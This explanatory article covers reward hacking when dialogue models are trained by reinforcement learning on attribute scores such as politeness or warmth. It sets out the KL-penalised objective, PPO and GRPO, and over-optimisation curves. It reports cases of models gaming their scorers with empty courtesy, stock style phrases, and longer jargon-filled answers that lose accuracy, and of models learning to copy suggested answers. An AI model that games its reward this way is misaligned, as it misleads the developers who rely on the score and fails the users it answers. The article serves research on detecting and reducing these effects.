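# Reward hacking and quality trade-offs when dialogue models are trained by reinforcement learning on a single attribute

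## How a dialogue model is trained on an attribute score

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to people in conversation. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of text, then on example replies that it learns to imitate (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score highly. Sometimes the score measures a single property of the reply, such as politeness, warmth, emotional intensity or fit with a persona. This property is called the attribute, and the score is called the attribute score. The scorer can be a classifier, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or a second language model acting as judge.

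The score usually rises with training, but relevance, meaning how well a reply fits the conversation so far, may fall. In *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2020) rewarded a chatbot for replies that a classifier labelled as female in style. When asked what it did in the morning, the trained model answered: "I went to the school. I like him. I like him." The classifier scored "I like him" highly, and the model had learned to add it to a generic sentence.

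### One training step

Take an invented case. A railway company wants a more courteous assistant and scores its replies with a politeness classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1. One conversation in the training data comes from a traveller who writes, "They've cancelled my 9:40 to Leeds. What can I take instead?" A timetable in the conversation lists a 10:15 from platform 4. All of this is the context, $x$. The dialogue model, seen as a probability distribution over replies to a given context, is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The policy samples a reply, $y$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It might come up with any of these:

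| Reply | Politeness score | Score minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer: "The 10:15, platform 4." | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Courteous answer: "I'm sorry about that. You can take the 10:15 from platform 4." | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Empty courtesy: "I'm so sorry to hear that, and thank you so much for getting in touch!" | 0.90 | +0.40 |

Only the reply goes into the classifier, so the missing train costs the empty courtesy nothing. The update then changes $\theta$ so as to reduce this loss:

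$$L(\theta) = -(R - R_b)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $R$ is the score of the sampled reply, $R_b$ is a baseline, $n$ is the number of tokens and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is the log-probability of the whole reply. Reducing the loss makes the reply more likely when $R$ is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) used this loss to train a model on politeness, with a constant baseline of 0.5.

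The formula comes from a short piece of calculus, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out in full. Training aims to raise the expected score, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)$. A change in $\theta$ alters the probabilities and leaves the scores alone, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\nabla\log\pi$, that sum equals

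$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

an average that a handful of sampled replies can estimate. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y\nabla\pi = \nabla 1 = 0$: the probabilities always sum to one. It does cut the noise. Without a baseline, every reply in the table would get a push upwards, the bare answer included, and the differences between them would emerge only over many samples.

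The update uses only the number the scorer outputs, so developers can use any scorer, including one they cannot inspect. The same number weights every token of the reply. If the courteous answer receives +0.30, the update reinforces the apology and the platform number with the same weight, although only the apology raised the score.

### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

Left to itself, this loop favours whatever the scorer rates highest. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The full objective is

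$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $D$ the collection of contexts, $r(x,y)$ the attribute score and $\beta \ge 0$ a coefficient that sets the price of drift. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

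$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree and grows when the policy favours replies that the reference model would rarely have given. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. In practice, training subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled reply.

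In the railway example, suppose that training has made the courteous answer twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the empty courtesy ten times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, their scores after the penalty are 0.73 and 0.67, so the courteous answer leads. With $\beta = 0.04$, they are 0.77 and 0.81, so the empty courtesy leads, as it would without the penalty. The coefficient is thus one of the settings that control optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the score up. Others are the weight on the reward and the number of training steps. The penalty does not measure relevance, so it would be small for empty courtesy if the reference model already produced a lot of it.

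*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential use of this KL penalty with style rewards, an idea it took from Jaques and colleagues. The researchers had a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model continue passages from books. People picked the most positive and happy of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other, and a reward model learned from 5,000 such choices. Labellers then preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. These percentages measure style. For other qualities, the researchers write that they "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality." In a companion experiment with a known sentiment score, letting the model drift further from the original raised the score but made the text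 less natural.

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they instead set a target distance (10 nats for sentiment, 6 for descriptiveness) and adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy was above the target and lowering it when the policy was below. Comparisons between training runs often need to match distances in this way, since a run that lost more relevance may just have moved further from the reference model.

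How to compute the KL penalty, and whether to use it at all, is not settled. A program has to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that even an unbiased estimate can give biased gradients, depending on where it enters the computation, and that such set-ups can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in 2026 for learning from human preferences, but notes that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also cites several works that improved results without it. That practice developed on tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. An attribute scorer does not check answers, and the KL term is the only part of the plain objective above that preserves relevance.

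### PPO and GRPO

Most of the experiments on large models use one of two refinements of the basic update. Both use the advantage, $A$, which is how much better a reply did than expected.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several steps on the same batch of sampled replies, which saves computation but risks changing the model too much. For each token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and it maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A)$, where $A$ is the token's advantage. Once the probability of a good token ($A > 0$) has risen by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, or that of a bad token ($A < 0$) has fallen by more than $\varepsilon$, the gradient for that token is zero until the next batch. To estimate $A$, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the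 reward still to come at each token.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of replies to the same context. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The three railway replies have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so their advantages are −1.39 for the bare answer, +0.46 for the courteous one and +0.93 for the empty courtesy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0.04, and put the KL term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the score.

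Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small score differences within a group, an effect that Lambert discusses for mathematics problems and that also applies to attributes. If every reply in a group scores between 0.90 and 0.92, the division makes those differences count as much as larger differences in other groups, even though they may only be noise in the scorer. Clipping does not prevent this, because it limits how far the policy moves from the previous batch, and many small steps can still take it far from the reference model.

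### Measuring relevance and quality

To find out whether relevance has suffered, researchers need a measure that was not used in training. If the scorer also does the final evaluation, a reply that it wrongly scored highly in training will score highly again. The same problem arises with human labellers. Ziegler and colleagues used the same labelling company for training labels and final evaluations, which they call "perilous" because the model has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling.

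Human ratings are the usual standard, but raters disagree. Niu and Bansal had two people rate each reply from 1 to 5 for dialogue quality, which covered relevance and coherence. The raters' agreement on quality, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.35. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, studied this problem using 1,053 ratings, each on 18 qualities, of 200 conversations about films. After allowing for strict and lenient raters, they estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. They also found a halo effect, in which ratings of accuracy, understanding, usefulness and satisfaction largely merged into one overall impression. The conversations were between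 humans, so the figures may not transfer exactly to dialogue models. Still, attribute training changes a reply's manner, and a rater who likes the manner could easily rate the reply as more relevant too.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, avoid the disagreement, but they can miss the loss if it appears only in situations they don't cover. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to write more warmly. The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, except for one small model on the knowledge test. But on questions about topics such as medicine and common falsehoods, they were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly.

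Language-model judges are cheap, can rate any conversation, and often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge's kappa with three human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.62 among the humans, although agreement was low on some of the qualities rated. However, these judges tend to favor answers for their surface form. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models of the 2024–25 generation pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Training on an attribute could therefore appear to improve quality because it changed the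 formatting.

### Three causes of lost quality

If the measurements are sound and relevance really has dropped, the score may have been at fault. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal the score stands for. The railway company wanted polite answers, but the empty courtesy scores 0.90 without answering. Adding "the 10:15 from platform 4" to the same reply would make it no less polite, so politeness did not require leaving out the answer.

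In other cases the goals themselves conflict. For example, the company may reward comforting replies, and the traveller may ask whether a ticket for the 9:40 is valid on the 10:15. It is not, but even a perfect measure of comfort might give "Yes, don't worry" the highest score. Repairing the scorer would not remove this trade-off, in which a gain on one goal comes with a loss on another.

The loss may also have little to do with either goal, because fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for other things and can make it forget skills. After enough training, the railway assistant might misread timetables. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and found that reinforcement learning left its other abilities nearly intact, while SFT eroded them. They attribute this to reinforcement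 learning working from replies the model already gives, so that it tends to find solutions close to the original model. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well, with a fitted curve accounting for 96% of the variation in a toy problem and 71% in the language models. SFT on data chosen to minimise that divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the original model matters more than the training method.

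*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT. The link between forgetting and KL divergence is less certain. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. Shenfeld and colleagues also rewarded success on a task, whereas an attribute score keeps rising as the model shows more of the attribute. Forgetting is probably the smallest of the three causes in most reinforcement-learning runs, but an experimenter should check for it.

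### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different pattern across three control experiments.

| Experiment | If reward hacking | If real conflict | If a side effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a scorer that catches the exploit, to the same level of the attribute as people judge it | Loss disappears | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Retrain with random scores, to the same KL divergence | No loss | No loss | Loss appears |
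| Ask for the attribute in a prompt, with no training | No loss | Loss appears | No loss |

Random scores are not a neutral control. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on coin-flip rewards, using prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompts kept a line of instructions for solving mathematics problems, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without that line, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A random-score control therefore has to use the same starting model and prompts as the training it is compared with, and average over several runs.

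A model can also be trained towards the opposite attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and used SFT to train two of their models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone could not explain the effect of warmth training. With reinforcement learning, flipping the sign of the reward is enough to train a rude model instead of a polite one, as Niu and Bansal point out.

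Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the prompting experiment. Models that were only instructed to be warm also became less reliable, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than in the fine-tuned models. This suggests a real conflict between warmth and reliability. However, the starting models had already been trained by their developers, quite possibly on human approval, and that training may have linked warmth with agreement. If a warm prompt triggers that link, the apparent conflict could be a result of earlier reward hacking.

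A more direct check for a single context is to write a reply that does well on both goals. Su and colleagues wrote one for their question about the morning: "I had my breakfast with my boyfriend." It answers the question in the style they wanted, so no conflict between style and relevance forced the model to repeat "I like him."

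## Why the score can rise while relevance falls

Su and colleagues' sentence about breakfast was both relevant and in the desired style, yet their model settled on replies that were in the desired style but not relevant. A simple mathematical model of training shows how this can happen. For any one context, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which we can use to work out which replies become more probable as optimisation pressure grows.

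### The policy that maximises the objective

Fix one context, and write $a(y)$ for the attribute score of reply $y$. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $a(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective and the reference model cancels:

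$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) traces the idea to relative-entropy policy search, a reinforcement-learning method that predates the idea's use on language models.

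Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, and $e^{a(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence that updates it. They also point out that with no penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring reply, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a very small $\beta$ gives nearly the same result, except that the reply must be one the reference model could have produced.

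For any two replies, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(a(y_1)-a(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Scoring 0.25 higher than another reply multiplies a reply's odds against it by 12 when $\beta=0.1$ and by 148 when $\beta=0.05$. Relevance affects the odds only through the reference model's existing preference for relevant replies, and a large enough difference in score outweighs that preference.

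The KL penalty also offers less protection than its size may suggest. Moving all the probability to a class of replies that the reference model gives with probability $p$ produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues permitted for sentiment would therefore allow a policy that gives only replies of a kind the reference model produced once in 22,000 times.

### Relevance follows a covariance

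Let $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure, and write $\pi_\lambda$ for the best policy at that pressure. Its log-probabilities are $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\lambda a(y)-\log Z(\lambda)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\lambda)$ is the mean score, $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a]$, and so

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(a(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a]\big).$$

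A reply gains probability whenever its score is above the current average. Now let $h(y)$ be the relevance of reply $y$. Multiplying by $h(y)$ and summing over replies gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[h\,(a-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h,a).$$

More pressure raises expected relevance while score and relevance have a positive covariance under the current policy, and lowers it once the covariance is negative. When $h$ is the score itself, the right-hand side becomes the score's variance, which cannot be negative, so more pressure never lowers the expected score, even when it lowers expected relevance. Gaikwad (2025) states this identity for a proxy and a true value in general in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*.

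With many contexts, the change in relevance is the average of the covariances within each context, so a correlation across the whole dataset can mislead. Suppose an assistant gives polite, relevant answers to complaints and curt, irrelevant ones to small talk. Politeness and relevance are then correlated across the dataset, even if the politest replies to any single complaint are the least relevant. The policy determines the reply but not the context, so only the relation within contexts matters.

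The covariance can change sign because the policy changes which replies are in competition. It equals a sum over pairs of replies:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h,a)=\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\,\pi_j\,(a_i-a_j)(h_i-h_j).$$

Each pair of replies counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities. At first the model still gives some replies that are poor in every way, and pairing these with good replies raises the covariance between score and relevance. Training makes the poor replies rare. The remaining pairs are between high-scoring replies, and the highest-scoring of these may be less relevant than the others.

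### An example with four replies

Suppose that a model has four possible replies to a message, and that developers reward style.

| Reply | Reference probability | Style | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and relevant | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Stylish and relevant | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Generic, with a stock style phrase | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Plain and off-topic | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Applying the formula at four levels of pressure gives these policies:

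| $\lambda$ | Plain, relevant | Stylish, relevant | Stock phrase | Off-topic | Mean style | Mean relevance | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 1% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.78 | +0.020 | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | 67% | 7% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.82 | −0.005 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1% | 66% | 32% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.039 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.30 | −0.022 | 3.73 |

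At $\lambda=0$ the covariance is positive mainly because the stylish, relevant reply scores higher than the off-topic one on both style and relevance. That pair contributes 0.017 of the total of 0.020. Relevance peaks at 0.82 when $\lambda$ is about 3.4 and returns to its starting level by about 6.6. At $\lambda=10$ almost all the covariance comes from the pair made up of the stylish, relevant reply and the stock phrase. The stock phrase becomes the more likely of the two at $\lambda=12.9$, where its 0.25 higher style score makes up for being 25 times rarer in the reference model.

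The correlation between style and relevance falls from +0.30 in the original model's replies to −0.90 at $\lambda=10$. A developer who tested the scorer on the original replies might conclude that rewarding style was safe.

The same arithmetic applies to both reward hacking and a real conflict between style and relevance. If people would rate the stock phrase only 0.5 for style, the scorer is wrong, and with a corrected scorer relevance would approach 0.90 as the pressure increased. If people agree with the 0.95, style and relevance conflict among the available replies. The formula does not cover side effects of fine-tuning, because it changes the relative odds of two replies only when their scores differ.

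In this example, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers relevance from 0.67 to 0.30. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) found the same sensitivity in practice in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to continue film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's output as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model reached a nearly optimal score, but a judge model rated the naturalness of its reviews close to zero. With a penalty, small changes in $\beta$ drastically altered the model's behaviour.

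Relevance may fall without rising first. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the true reward can change as optimization pressure on a proxy grows: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They study methods that sample several replies and choose among them by score. For one of these methods, which approximates $\pi_\lambda$, they use the point of zero covariance to locate the peak in true reward.

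They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point, but this is too broad. Adding a fifth reply to the example, with reference probability 0.001 (taken from the plain, relevant reply), style 1.0 and relevance 0.9, gives a counterexample. Relevance then peaks at 0.82, falls to about 0.40 near $\lambda=24$, and climbs back to 0.86 by $\lambda=100$ as the fifth reply displaces the stock phrase. The theorem does hold when relevance, plotted against the score, changes direction at most once, as it does for the original four replies. In a real model, nobody knows the shape of that plot at scores the model has not yet reached, so a developer who sees relevance falling cannot tell from the theorem alone whether it would recover.

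### Adding relevance to the reward

An obvious response is to reward relevance as well. Let the reward be $w_a a+w_h h$, a weighted sum of the two scores. The best policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(w_a a(y)+w_h h(y))/\beta}$, and differentiating as before gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{\partial w_a}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,a)}{\beta},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{\partial w_h}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\beta}.$$

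The covariance and variance are taken over replies from the policy trained on both rewards. Raising the weight on style still lowers relevance whenever the two are negatively correlated among that policy's replies. Raising the weight on relevance changes expected style by the same $\mathrm{Cov}(h,a)/\beta$.

In the example, the stock phrase scores 0.25 higher than the stylish, relevant reply on style and 0.70 lower on relevance. The weight on relevance must therefore be at least 0.36 times the weight on style, or the policy will favor the stock phrase once $\beta$ is small enough. With weights of 1 on style and 0.2 on relevance, and $\beta=0.05$, the stock phrase has a probability of 27% instead of 86%, but a smaller $\beta$ would undo this improvement. With equal weights, the policy gives the stylish, relevant reply almost every time.

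Developers do not know these gaps in advance, so they have to search for the weights. Rita and colleagues did this in a summarisation experiment that combined a preference model's score with a length penalty. A relevance score added to the reward is also a proxy. If it rewards replies for repeating words from the question, for example, it pulls the policy towards repetition, and true relevance changes according to its covariance with the flawed score.

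### How real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but Korbak and colleagues note that a neural network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. A network also uses the same parameters for every context, so an update that makes a stock phrase more likely in one conversation may, as a side effect, make it more likely in others where it earns no reward.

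The model also learns only from the replies sampled during training. The stock phrase in the example has a reference probability of 0.01, so it is absent from 92% of groups of 8 samples and 53% of groups of 64. Two runs with the same settings may first sample it at very different times. A run that ends early may never sample it, and would look safe for that reason.

The gradient of the KL penalty may also be wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples. The simpler one, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, gives the correct gradient when training subtracts it from the score. When it is put in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so $\beta$ adds noise without restraining the policy. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss, and the gradient of that estimate is biased, so GRPO does not optimise the objective above.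 Runs with this setup were still stable, but putting the same estimate in the reward led to collapse. For these reasons, one cannot find the policy's position on the $\lambda$ scale by inverting the $\beta$ in a training script.

Longer training can have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. An idealised update multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\eta a(y)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $k$ such updates with no KL penalty, the policy is exactly $\pi_\lambda$ with $\lambda=\eta k$. Gradient steps on a network follow this path only roughly.

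A version of the covariance result needs no optimum. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a single training step. Let $\omega(y)=\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$ be the factor by which the step changes a reply's probability. The mean of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities sum to one. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[h]-\mathbb{E}_t[h]=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega h]-\mathbb{E}_t[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_t[h]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega,h).$$

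This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. It holds for any update, provided that the new policy gives no reply that was impossible under the old one. However, $\omega$ is known only after the update, so the equation can be used to explain a change in relevance but not to predict it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models. In one experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered arithmetic questions with four options each, and the prompt included an answer suggested by someone else. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the trained models. When the suggestions in training had been right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect ended near zero. When they had been right 75% or 90% of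 the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, as did one of three at 50%. With four options, a suggestion that is right more than a quarter of the time beats guessing, so following it goes with higher reward. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016.

The reward in that experiment had no flaw, and the habit it strengthened did harm only when the suggestions turned bad. With identical settings, one run produced a model that did the sums and another produced a model that copied, so the starting correlation did not determine the outcome. In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model. Predicted and measured changes per step had a correlation of 0.98.

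### Measured over-optimisation curves

To trace the whole rise and fall, researchers need a true score for a very large number of replies, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, an approach that later work has copied. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

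The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d),\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d).$$

The left-hand formula is for reinforcement learning with PPO. The right-hand one is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$ for PPO and $d=\alpha/(2\gamma)$ for best-of-$n$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

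The covariance result explains why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale. For small $\lambda$, relevance changes by about $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(h,a)$, and the KL divergence is about $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(a)/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]-\mathbb{E}_0[h]\approx\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_h\,d,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and relevance under the reference model and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of relevance. The curve therefore starts as a straight line in $d$ whose slope depends on the initial correlation. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero instead, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails there.

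Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score $h$ plus an independent error $z$, then $e^{\lambda(h+z)}$ factors into $e^{\lambda h}$ and $e^{\lambda z}$, so $h$ and $z$ stay independent at every $\lambda$. The covariance of $h$ with the proxy is then the variance of $h$, which is never negative. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, attributing the decline mainly to the proxy scoring replies unlike those it was trained on, where its relation to the gold score weakens. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

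Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline in gold score and raised the scores reached, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

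Distances are hard to compare across methods and models. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the open model Pythia without a reference model. The 2.8-billion-parameter version over-optimised severely at distances where the smaller and larger versions did not immediately collapse. The shape of the curve seems more general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

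In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied what determines the peak, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, the fitted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Reweighting the sampled replies with the exponential formula for $\pi^*$ gave nearly the same fit. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

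This is slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gain from a simplified model in which gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of possible replies that suit the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original model cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation. The suggested remedy is to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. The experiments selected and reweighted replies without training a policy, so they do not show whether PPO or GRPO would reach the same peaks.

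These laws cover only part of the problem with attribute rewards. The proxies in these experiments were meant to measure the gold score, and more data made them more accurate. More data on politeness also improves a measure of politeness, but it does not remove a real conflict between politeness and relevance.

The fall can also begin within a few dozen steps. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. A measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.89 to 0.94. Throughout training, the correlation between the proxy reward and true accuracy stayed near zero and was often negative. By the end, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a set of 320 questions, and its answers were 86 words longer and contained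 more citations and legal jargon.

The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If values this small were totals over whole replies, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points between the two checkpoints, so the figure is probably an average per token. A developer who mistook it for the total would have thought the model had barely changed.

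## Conditions under which optimising a proxy does harm

The legal-reasoning model lost accuracy while its reward rose, and *Better Call Reward* gives a general reason. If a reward depends only on surface features and does not penalise noncommittal answers, a policy that never commits to an answer is optimal. Other researchers have proved broader results, often under the name of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of the law holds that any measure stops being useful as soon as people aim for it. That is too strong, because mild pressure on an imperfect score can improve replies. The formal results rest on explicit assumptions, and dialogue training meets only some of them.

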